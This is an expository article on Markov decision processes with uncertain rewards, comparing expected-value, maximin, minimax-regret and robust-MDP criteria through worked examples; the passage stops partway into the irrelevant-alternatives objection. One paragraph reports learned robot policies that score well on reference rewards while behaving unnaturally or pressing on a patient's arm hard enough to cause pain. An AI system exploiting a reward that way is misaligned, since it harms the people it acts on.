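# Minimax regret and percentile criteria for Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards

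## Planning when the reward is uncertain

Planning under reward uncertainty means choosing how an agent should act when it can predict the effects of its actions but does not know exactly how much each effect is worth. The reward function gives the worth of each action in each situation as a number, called the reward. Often the only information about this function comes from a person who demonstrates a task or says which of two outcomes is better, and many different reward functions fit that information. The agent must still choose one way of behaving, and researchers have proposed several criteria for the choice: the highest average performance over the possible rewards, the best performance under the least favourable reward, the smallest worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best that was achievable under the true reward), the highest level of performance that the agent reaches with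 a chosen probability, and the highest average over some fraction of the worst cases.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the version with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The starting distribution p₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

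A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy may choose among actions at random. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

When the reward function is known, some stationary deterministic policy achieves the highest possible return from every starting state. Grand-Clément gives a proof of this classical result, and standard algorithms find such a policy. But when two reward functions are possible, the best policy for one may do badly under the other.

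### Occupancy frequencies

A policy's probabilities are awkward to optimise directly because the return can contain products of them. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent makes two choices in a row, taking a certain action with probability x at the first and y at the second. The return then contains the product xy, and longer problems produce longer products. The return is therefore not a linear function of the policy, and in general it is not concave either.

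A change of variables removes this difficulty. The occupancy frequency f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

One way to compute a return is to add up the expected rewards step by step. Another is to count first how often each state-action pair occurs, in discounted terms, and then multiply each count by its reward. The totals agree, because the second calculation only regroups the terms of the first. So

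return = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a) = f · r,

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs, and f and r stand for the lists of frequencies and rewards written as vectors.

Not every list of non-negative numbers can be a list of frequencies. The discounted time that the agent spends in a state has to match the discounted flow into it, which comes from starting there or from arriving one step after being somewhere else. For every state s′, then,

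Σₐ f(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a), with every f(s, a) ≥ 0.

These flow constraints are linear, and they describe the achievable frequencies exactly. The agent can also go back from frequencies to a policy: in state s it takes action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of the frequencies of all actions in s. (If that sum is zero the agent never visits s, and any action will do.)

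In a small example from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly moves from a start state to a good state G or a bad state B, then back to the start. Suppose that one action always leads to G and the other always to B, that the agent picks the first with probability x, and that γ = 0.9. The frequencies are about 5.26 for the start state, 4.74x for G and 4.74(1 − x) for B. They add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, as they do for every policy. If only G pays a reward, of 1 per visit, the return is 4.74x. If only B pays that reward instead, the frequencies don't change, but the return becomes 4.74(1 − x).

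The return f · r is linear in the frequencies when the reward is fixed, and linear in the reward when the policy is fixed. Most methods for uncertain rewards rely on both properties. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Randomised policies fill in the region between the corners and make it convex, so any weighted average of two achievable frequency vectors is also achievable. The flow constraints don't involve the reward, so an agent that is unsure of the reward still knows exactly which frequencies it can choose from, whereas uncertainty about the transition probabilities would make the region itself uncertain. Grand-Clément attributes the comparative ease of handling reward uncertainty to the return being linear in r but generally not in the transition probabilities.

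### Why rewards are hard to write down

Planning under reward uncertainty matters largely because people can't simply state the reward they have in mind. Regan and Boutilier (2012) give three reasons for this in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. First, people have to turn a sense of good and bad into precise numbers, and decision analysts have long found that people are poor at quantifying how strong their preferences are. Second, they have to do this for every state and action. Third, they easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value. A state may seem good only because it leads to other good states, and a designer who rewards it for that reason counts the same benefit twice.

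*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes current practice, even among specialists, as largely trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates this in a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise reward code. Its tests score the resulting behaviour with reference rewards that come with each simulated task. In the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. The researchers' second check depends less on taste. They scripted policies that hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable reward. In another task, where a robot must scratch a patient's itch, a policy scored well on the reference reward while at one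 point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

On this evidence, it is better to treat a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants than as a full statement of it. The agent then needs to represent its remaining uncertainty about what the designer wants.

### Feasible sets and posteriors

One way to represent an uncertain reward is with a feasible reward set R, which contains every reward function consistent with what the agent knows. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defines an imprecise-reward MDP as an ordinary MDP with such a set in place of the single reward function. The paper takes R to be a bounded polytope, the set of all reward functions r that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities.

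Linear inequalities can express several kinds of evidence about the reward. A domain expert may supply upper and lower bounds on some rewards. A user may answer questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where a yes raises the lower bound to b and a no reduces the upper bound to b. Observed behaviour also gives linear constraints if we assume that the person acted optimally. If the person's policy has frequencies f*, the reward must satisfy r · f* ≥ r · g for every achievable g, and each of these conditions is linear in r.

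Comparisons between trajectories (complete runs of states and actions) also give linear constraints on the reward. Shi and Knox describe each trajectory by a list of measured outcomes x, such as trip time and cost, and take the reward to be a weighted sum w · x. If a person prefers the first trajectory to the second, then w · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0. Each answer therefore rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin.

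These cuts never reveal the overall size of the weights because, as Shi and Knox point out, only the direction of the weights affects preferences between trajectories. Doubling every weight leaves those preferences unchanged. Size also has no effect on which policy is best under a single reward, but it matters when a criterion compares returns across rewards. Doubling one candidate reward doubles its contribution to an average and doubles any loss that the agent suffers under it. Such a criterion therefore needs a convention for putting the candidates on a common scale, such as fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, and the choice of convention can change which policy ranks highest.

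The feasible set may also be a short list of reward functions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite set of candidate MDPs that share their states, actions and discount factor. When the candidates differ only in their rewards, the set is equivalent to a finite set of reward functions.

The other representation is a reward posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. According to *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), an agent might carry over such a distribution from earlier tasks, infer it from demonstrations, or infer it from a reward that a human wrote down, treated as a proxy for the reward the human meant. The distribution rarely has a convenient formula. In practice, an algorithm draws N sample reward functions from it and gives each one probability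 1/N, so the posterior also becomes a list, but with weights. Under a posterior, the return f · r of a fixed policy is random, with an average, a spread and a lower tail.

Unlike a posterior, a feasible set requires no prior beliefs and no account of how likely people are to make mistakes, but it treats a far-fetched reward and a very plausible one equally. A posterior can be reduced to the set of rewards it does not exclude, but the result may be useless. A Gaussian posterior, for example, excludes no rewards, so the set contains all of them. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with a common family of distributions over transition probabilities, where planning for the worst member of the set means planning for every conceivable transition.

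### Uncertainty that does not average out

Even with a fixed reward function, two runs of the same policy in one MDP may earn different totals because transitions are partly random. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use two thought experiments to separate this variation from the variation caused by uncertainty about the MDP. In the first, someone runs a fixed policy several times in a single MDP, and the spread of the results is the internal uncertainty. In the second, someone draws several MDPs from the posterior, runs the same policy many times in each, and records only the average for each MDP. Averaging largely removes the effect of chance, so the remaining differences between the averages are the parametric uncertainty. Other authors, including Rigter (2023) in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the chance in each run aleatoric and the lack of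 knowledge epistemic.

Averaging over 100 independent runs cuts the typical error due to chance to a tenth of its size in a single run, but it doesn't reduce the error from a mistaken reward function, because every run uses the same function. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply this argument to planners who stock relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a famine. The planners care about total cost over many kinds of item, so chance variation in the costs of individual items largely cancels out and the unknown parameters become the main source of variation.

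The return f · r is already an expectation over transitions, so a criterion based only on returns doesn't account for how much outcomes vary because of random transitions. Such a criterion suits a policy that will run many times, but is less suitable for a one-off decision. Rigter gives the example of a treatment plan that works best for most patients but harms a few. A patient who will undergo the treatment once has reason to care about the spread of outcomes even when the reward is known exactly.

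A further assumption is that the agent does not learn the reward as it acts. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz state explicitly that the planner selects a policy at the start and carries it out without ever learning the parameters' values. The assumption is usually realistic for human preferences, and Regan and Boutilier call the idea that an agent can observe its reward "a convenient fiction".

Whether the agent is assumed to see its rewards can make a large difference to the return it can guarantee. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never sees its rewards can do no better than choose at random at each step, which guarantees an expected return of 5. An agent that sees them can choose at random once, then keep that action if the reward was 1 and switch if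 it was 0, which guarantees 9.5. The advantage disappears if the feasible set also contains every mixture of the two reward functions. One such mixture gives 0.5 for either action, so every policy earns exactly 5 under it, however much the agent observes.

### A running example

A small problem shows how the criteria differ. The agent starts in a single state and takes one of three actions, A, B or C, each of which ends the episode. There are three candidate reward functions on a common scale, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

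| Action | Return under reward 1 (probability 0.6) | Return under reward 2 (probability 0.3) | Return under reward 3 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −5 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent makes only one choice, so the occupancy frequencies are the probabilities with which it takes A, B and C, and the flow constraints only require these to add up to 1. The three columns form a feasible set, and together with their probabilities they form a posterior.

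The 0.1 above the last column reflects uncertainty about the reward, not random variation between episodes. If an agent takes A in a thousand episodes, there is a one-in-ten chance that it earns −5 in all of them, rather than in roughly a hundred. Reasonable decision rules select different actions for this agent.

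## Planning for the average reward and for the worst reward

If an agent has a reward posterior, it can choose the policy with the highest average return. In the running example, A returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 7.3 on average, against 6.4 for B and 3 for C, so the agent takes A. If it has only a feasible set, or wants a guarantee, it can compare the lowest return of each action. The lowest returns are −5 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so it takes C.

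### Replacing the posterior with its mean

Suppose the posterior gives probability pᵢ to the reward function rᵢ. The average return of a policy with frequencies f is

Σᵢ pᵢ (f · rᵢ) = f · (Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ) = f · r̄,

where r̄ is the mean reward, the average of the candidate rewards at each state-action pair. The middle step uses only the fact that the return is linear in the reward. It means that the agent can discard everything in the posterior except r̄ and give r̄ to an ordinary MDP solver. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same choice, however much their spreads differ.

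Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this result for an agent that learns from an expert's behaviour. They wanted to minimise the expected loss, meaning the average gap between what the best policy for the true reward would have earned and what the agent's policy earns. That looks harder, since the best policy changes with the reward. But the expected loss equals

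Σᵢ pᵢ (max over g of g · rᵢ) − f · r̄,

and the agent's policy f appears only in the second term. Minimising the expected loss is therefore the same as maximising the average return. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same fact.

The theorem in the 2007 paper also covers other ways of combining the losses from different starting states, such as the square root of their summed squares, but this extension is false. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. One policy loses 1 from the first state under reward 1, and 1 from the second state under reward 2. Another loses 1 from the first state and 1.1 from the second, both under reward 1. The first policy is better under the mean reward, because its summed loss averages 1 rather than 1.05. If the losses are instead combined by the square root of their summed squares, the first policy's average loss is still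 1, but the second's is only about 0.74, so the second policy is better. The result does hold when a starting distribution fixes how much each state counts, because each policy then has a single return under each reward.

Planning for the mean reward can lead to a different action than planning for the most probable reward. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards and three actions. The first action returns 10 under one reward and 0 under the other, the second does the reverse, and the third returns 6 under both. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the agent takes the third action, even though it is not the best choice under either reward. Averaging can therefore produce a compromise even when the agent is not risk-averse. When the aim is to estimate the reward itself, Ramachandran and Amir also prefer the mean to the most probable reward, because posteriors learned from behaviour typically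 have several peaks.

### The argument from expected utility

The best-known argument for averaging is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. It assumes that a person can rank any two gambles, that the rankings are transitive, and that sufficiently small changes in the probabilities don't reverse a strict preference. It also assumes independence, meaning that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change which one the person prefers. Under these conditions, there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

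Choosing a policy under a posterior over rewards is a gamble in two stages. The first stage determines the true reward, and the second determines the transitions. The return f · r already averages over the second stage. An agent that averages over transitions but not over rewards treats a one-in-ten chance differently depending on which stage it comes from, and the independence axiom gives no reason to do so.

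A policy with a high average reward can still carry a small chance of disaster, which is the usual objection to planning for the average. Brown and colleagues argue that ignoring risk can lead to overly aggressive policies whose performance varies too much for fields such as medicine or driving. In their example, a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road ahead should slow down or change lanes, even if the object is probably harmless.

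Someone who favours averaging can reply that the average does give the disaster its proper weight. In the running example, A beats B only if its return under reward 3 is above −14. If the true harm were −50, A's average return would fall to 2.8 and the agent would choose B. On this view, anyone who finds A reckless thinks that −5 understates the harm, and should correct that figure and keep using the average.

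The reply is sound if the numbers are utilities. Decision analysts measure utilities with the standard gamble, which Regan and Boutilier suggest for asking people about rewards. The person compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the person is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst, the guaranteed outcome has utility 0.9. That number already reflects the person's caution about gambles, so an agent that adds more caution counts it twice.

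Rewards are often quantities such as money or points in a game, though, and a person may reasonably turn down some fair bets in them. The agent should then average u(f · r), where u is concave, meaning it rises more slowly at higher returns. The mean reward isn't enough to calculate this average. The problem is still manageable because u(f · r) is concave in f, but an ordinary MDP solver won't solve it.

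A harder problem is that the theorem fixes each utility function only up to its unit and zero point. Standard gambles can establish how outcomes compare under one candidate reward, but not how a unit of reward 1 compares with a unit of reward 3. In the running example, suppose we multiply all the returns under reward 3 by k. The average returns become 7.8 − 0.5k for A, 6.3 + 0.1k for B and 2.7 + 0.3k for C. A is best for k below 2.5, B for k between 2.5 and 18, and C for k above 18. The expected-utility argument implies that the agent should average, but it doesn't determine k.

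Sampling can also remove a disaster from the average. If an algorithm represents the posterior by 100 independent samples, and a catastrophic reward has probability 1 in 1,000, the samples miss it about 90% of the time, and the computed mean then leaves it out. So the objection applies to many posteriors that people actually compute, but less to averaging as a principle. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows its agent to plan for either expected return or a risk-averse criterion.

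### The best guaranteed return

The maximin rule needs no probabilities. The agent chooses f to achieve

max over f of ( min over r ∈ R of f · r ).

If z is the resulting value, the policy returns at least z under every reward in the feasible set R. No other policy has a higher guarantee, but the guarantee depends on R containing the true reward.

Maximin also has a justification in terms of preferences. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) builds on a line of economic theory that began with Gilboa and Schmeidler, who weakened the independence condition. They derived a decision rule in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and judges each choice by its lowest average utility over that set. Maximin over rewards is the extreme case in which the set contains every distribution on R.

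The rule is easiest to defend when an opponent actually chooses the reward. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places sensors it can't detect. The cost of being in each location depends on where the sensors are. They treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and found that the robot should generally choose its path at random, because the opponent could put the sensors along a fixed path.

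Their paper also describes a case without an opponent. Three judges assess a welding robot, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision, and each judge can eliminate it. The robot's designer should therefore maximise the lowest of the three scores. Probabilities over the judges would be irrelevant, since all three scores count.

With a finite list of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₖ, the computation is a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved efficiently with standard software. The agent maximises a number z subject to f · rᵢ ≥ z for every i and the flow constraints on f. McMahan and colleagues developed a faster algorithm for large maps. It keeps short lists of paths and sensor placements, solves the small game between them, and expands the lists with each side's best reply to the other's current strategy. It stops when neither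 side has a better reply. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, the algorithm took 18 seconds, whereas solving the full program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

### One linear program for a polytope of rewards

A polytope contains infinitely many rewards, but a linear function reaches its minimum at one of the corners, so checking those would be enough. There may still be far too many to list. In one of Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the MDPs had 10 states and 5 actions, with separate bounds on each of the 50 rewards. These bounds form a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion, but linear programming duality makes it unnecessary to list them.

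Write the feasible set as all r with Cr ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of d give one inequality. Fix a policy f, and choose a non-negative multiplier for each inequality so that the vector λ of multipliers satisfies Cᵀλ = −f. Then, for every feasible r,

f · r = −λ · (Cr) ≥ −λ · d,

because Cr is at most d and the multipliers are non-negative. Each suitable λ thus proves a lower bound on the policy's return over the whole set. The duality theorem states that, for a non-empty bounded polytope, the best of these bounds equals the true minimum. The agent can therefore search for the policy and its proof together:

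maximise −d · λ over f and λ, subject to Cᵀλ = −f, λ ≥ 0, and the flow constraints with f ≥ 0.

This is a single linear program. Compared with the program for a known reward, it has one extra variable for each inequality and one extra equation for each state-action pair.

Duality also connects maximin planning to planning for the average reward. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) show in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that for convex sets of rewards the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. R then contains a least favourable reward r* for which the best achievable return equals the maximin value, and the maximin policy is one of the best policies for r*. An agent whose posterior mean is r* could therefore choose the same policy. In the running example, r* is reward 3.

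McMahan and colleagues point out that an ordinary solver given r* may still return the wrong policy. In the earlier example, where only one of two actions gives a reward, the least favourable reward is the even mixture. Always taking the first action is optimal for that mixture but guarantees nothing, whereas choosing at random guarantees an expected reward of 5.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule between these two. Their agent partly knows the distribution of the parameters and maximises its average return under the least favourable distribution consistent with what it knows. When only the reward is uncertain, each distribution matters only through its mean reward, because the return is linear in the reward. The agent therefore applies maximin to a set of mean rewards. This set is a single point if the agent knows the distribution,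 and the convex hull of R (R with all its mixtures) if it knows nothing.

### Separate intervals for each reward

Suppose that the agent knows only a lower bound l(s, a) and an upper bound u(s, a) for each reward, and any combination of values within the bounds is possible. Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so lowering a reward can never raise a return. Every policy therefore does worst when all the rewards sit at their lower bounds:

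min over r of f · r = f · l.

Maximin planning then amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward l, and the upper bounds have no effect.

The dual program gives the same answer. Its objective simplifies to f · l − (u − l) · ν, where ν contains the multipliers on the upper bounds. Since u − l and ν are both non-negative, setting ν to zero is always optimal. A reward between 0 and 1,000 therefore counts for no more than a reward between 0 and 1. Learning that an upper bound is lower than the agent thought can't change the maximin policy either, unless it also rules out some low rewards.

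Gadot and colleagues describe intervals by a central reward r₀ and a radius α(s, a) on each side. The guaranteed return is then f · r₀ minus the sum of f(s, a) α(s, a) over all pairs, so visits to pairs with wide intervals incur a larger penalty. When every interval has the same radius α, the penalty is α/(1 − γ) for every policy, because the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). The maximin policy is therefore the best policy for the central reward. An agent that averages over a distribution with mean r₀ would choose the same policy, but the return it expects would be higher by α/(1 − γ).

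### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

Most work on maximin planning concerns uncertain transition probabilities, and the resulting models are called robust MDPs. In Iyengar's version, each state-action pair has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state. For a discounted problem, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p ∈ P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

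where the sum runs over next states s′. This is the usual recursion for solving an MDP, with a worst-case calculation inside it.

The recursion relies on an assumption called rectangularity. Iyengar explains it as a form of independence in which an adversary's choice of distribution at one state-action pair doesn't limit its later choices. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if it consists of all combinations of separate choices for each state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if the separate choices are for whole states, so that actions in the same state may be linked. If each state-action pair has its own reward interval, the set of possible rewards is (s, a)-rectangular.

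Rectangular models became popular because they take little computation to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found sets based on statistical likelihood for which the robust recursion takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than the ordinary one. They also warned that intervals around each transition probability can represent statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity isn't always appropriate. For uncertain transitions, however, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets are the only tractable models if the rewards can be anything.

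The assumption is unnecessary for rewards. The linear program above works with any polytope, including one that links rewards in different states. Brown and colleagues note the same advantage for their method. Such links are common. For example, if a designer doesn't know how much a passenger values time, that one unknown weight affects the reward in every state of the journey.

Ignoring a link between rewards can lead an agent to give up a large return. Suppose that an agent can visit two sites, and knows that their rewards are non-negative and add up to 10, but not how they divide. Without discounting, visiting both sites returns exactly 10 under every feasible reward. A rectangular model keeps only the range of 0 to 10 for each site, so it includes the impossible case in which both rewards are 0. An agent that plans for the worst case with this model would choose any alternative guaranteed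 to return more than 0 over visiting both sites. Gadot and colleagues prove that the robust recursion always makes this kind of error on linked rewards, because it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the real one.

The researchers propose replacing the s-rectangular set with a ball around the central reward, which limits the total size of the errors in all rewards together. With Euclidean distance and radius α, the guaranteed return is f · r₀ − α‖f‖, where r₀ is the central reward and ‖f‖ is the length of the policy's frequency vector f. The worst-case reward takes most away from the state-action pairs that the policy visits most, so a good policy spreads its visits. In an experiment with correlated Gaussian errors, the researchers drew 1,000 test rewards and compared average returns over the worst 5%. Policies trained with the ball did better than policies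 trained with an s-rectangular set, and their performance depended less on the choice of radius. The test measures performance in a probabilistic tail rather than a strict worst case, which makes it a fair check on whether guarding against an s-rectangular set helps when errors are correlated.

### The charge of over-caution

Critics of maximin object to its caution as well as to badly chosen reward sets. Regan and Boutilier call its policies conservative because they optimise against the worst possible reward. Brown and colleagues describe an agent that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They argue that a robot vacuum cleaner needs less caution around a strange floor pattern than a self-driving car needs around a strange object. They also note that a self-driving car that considers only improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

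The running example shows how much average return an agent can give up for the guarantee. Action C returns 2 more than B under reward 3 but 5 less under reward 1, which is six times as probable. Raising B's return under reward 1 from 8 to 8,000 would not change a maximin agent's choice.

A defender of maximin can answer that far-fetched rewards shouldn't be in the set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in a paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, take this approach. They build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability and apply maximin to that region, so the guarantee holds with at least that probability. But the maximin choice then depends heavily on the region's boundary. In the running example, a 90% region can leave out reward 3, which moves the choice from C all the way to A. Deciding what to leave out also requires judging how plausible the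 rewards are, and maximin was attractive partly because it didn't require that.

Even with a well-chosen set of candidate rewards, the maximin choice depends on the zero point of each reward. If we add a fourth candidate to the example, under which A returns −20, B −21 and C −22, these become the lowest returns of the three actions, so a maximin agent switches from C to A. It switches even though the actions differ by at most 2 under the new reward and A is still 8 worse than C under reward 3. Adding 25 to every return under the fourth reward changes no preference between policies under that reward, but the agent goes back to C. Averaging doesn't have this defect, because the added constant raises every action's average equally. Regret avoids it without using probabilities, by comparing each return with the best one available under the same reward.

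## Minimising the worst-case regret

Adding a constant to every return under a reward doesn't affect a choice based on regret, because the best return rises by the same amount. Under the fourth candidate reward, which made a maximin agent switch from C to A, the regrets of A, B and C are only 0, 1 and 2, with or without the extra 25.

### Definition and guarantee

Regan and Boutilier define the criterion in three steps. The regret of a policy with frequencies f, under a reward r, is

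Reg(f, r) = (max over g of g · r) − f · r,

where g ranges over all achievable frequencies. The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible set:

MR(f) = max over r ∈ R of Reg(f, r).

The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

MMR = min over f of MR(f).

In the running example, the best returns under the three rewards are 10, 6 and 3. An action's regret under each reward is the best return for that reward minus the action's own return.

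| Action | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Regret under reward 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The agent takes B, which neither the average nor the worst-case rule selected.

The definition describes a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and an adversary then picks a feasible reward together with the best policy for that reward. The adversary's payoff is the gap between the two policies' returns under that reward. In the maximin game, the adversary looks for a reward that makes the planner's return low. Here a low return isn't enough, because a reward under which every policy does equally badly produces no gap.

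If the minimax regret is δ, no policy beats the chosen one by more than δ under any feasible reward. If δ is zero, the chosen policy is optimal under every feasible reward, so the agent doesn't need to know more about the reward.

This guarantee also limits how far the chosen policy can fall short under other criteria. For every reward, its return is at least that of any other policy minus δ, so its average return is within δ of the best average and its lowest return is within δ of the maximin value. The same reasoning applies to the percentile value and to CVaR, since both fall by exactly δ when every return falls by δ. In the example, δ is 2, and action B averages 6.4 against A's 7.3, while its lowest return is 1 against C's 3. When δ is small, the minimax-regret policy is close to optimal under all of these criteria, so the choice between them matters little.

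In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, "regret" usually means the total shortfall over many training episodes. Here it means the shortfall of a fixed policy over a single episode. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) draw this distinction in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*.

### Origins

The criterion comes from statistics. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the act whose largest possible loss is smallest, which is maximin stated in terms of losses. Leonard Savage replaced the loss with the shortfall from the best available act, and *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is usually cited for the result. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, claims little credit for the change. In the problems that Wald regarded as typical, the best act in every circumstance had zero loss, so the two rules coincided.

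Savage called the shortfall "loss" and disliked the name "regret" because it might suggest that the person eventually finds out how much was lost. His objection applies to uncertain rewards, since an agent that never observes its reward does not learn its regret.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, applied the rule to uncertainty about what a person wants. Their software recommends a product configuration when it has only bounds on the customer's utility function. It chooses the configuration with the smallest worst-case loss over all the utility functions the bounds allow. A configuration is a single choice, with no states or transitions. Regan and Boutilier extended the approach to MDPs in 2009, and Xu and Mannor published a study of regret in MDPs with uncertain parameters the same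 year.

### The case for regret

Regan and Boutilier's main argument for minimax regret is that a low return counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. Under maximin, a reward that is bad for every policy can determine which policy is chosen. Rigter and colleagues cite Xu and Mannor for a similar argument, that minimising worst-case regret is less conservative than maximising worst-case return but still robust, because it limits how far from optimal the policy can be.

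Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same point about infrastructure investments. They add that a planner who minimises the largest cost has to estimate even the costs that the decision can't influence. For instance, a plan for electricity generation would depend on the cost of building hydrogen pipelines, because that cost affects which scenario looks worst. Such costs cancel out of the regret, which subtracts the cost of the best decision in the same scenario.

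They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each of the six costs uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives the lowest possible figure, 0.325. Minimising regret therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement without using the probabilities. The problems were tiny and the two scenarios were symmetric, which favours a rule that treats scenarios alike, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to larger problems.

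Savage thought the decisive argument against maximin was that it can lead an agent to ignore useful evidence. Suppose a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. The person can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test gives an average of −1.09, whereas throwing the ladder away always gives −1. A maximin agent therefore ignores the test and throws the ladder away, as it would with any imperfect test. A minimax regret agent would use the test, because throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, while following the test has an average regret of at most 0.09. An agent that can ask its user questions similarly needs a criterion under which the answers have value.

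### Why randomising helps

For a fixed reward, the best achievable return is a constant, so regret is linear in f. If an agent follows one policy with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, its expected regret under each reward is the average of the two policies' regrets, weighted by those probabilities. Two policies often have their largest regrets under different rewards, and a mixture of them can then have a smaller maximum regret than either.

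Suppose that only A and C are available. The best returns under the three rewards are still 10, 6 and 3, so A has a maximum regret of 8, under reward 3, and C has a maximum regret of 7, under reward 1. C is therefore the better fixed choice. If the agent takes A with probability x and C otherwise, its expected regrets are 7(1 − x), 3(1 − x) and 8x. The largest of these is smallest when 7(1 − x) = 8x, which gives x = 7/15 and a maximum regret of 56/15, or about 3.73, just over half that of always choosing C.

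Savage's simplest example has the same structure. A person can accept or refuse an even bet of 1 unit. Refusing a winning bet has a regret of 1, and so does accepting a losing one. Tossing a fair coin to decide has an expected regret of ½, whether the bet would win or lose.

An agent that minimises its maximum regret without randomising may choose an option that is worse than a randomised choice under every reward. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three options have regrets of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) in three scenarios. An agent that must pick a single option would choose the first, because its maximum regret of 4 is the smallest. But tossing a fair coin between the other two gives expected regrets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower in every scenario.

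Randomising doesn't always help. With B available in the running example, no mixture has a maximum regret below 2. With equal weight on rewards 1 and 3, the average regret is 4 for A, 2 for B and 3.5 for C. Every mixture therefore has an average regret of at least 2, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its average.

The figure of 3.73 is an average over the agent's own random choice. The agent ends up taking either A or C, and its regret may then be 8 or 7. The average is the natural measure for a policy that runs thousands of times and randomises afresh in each run, but a user who will face the decision only once may reasonably find it less reassuring.

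### The irrelevant-alternatives objection

The most serious objection to minimax regret is that making a third policy available can reverse the agent's ranking of two others, even if the agent would never use the third. This violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

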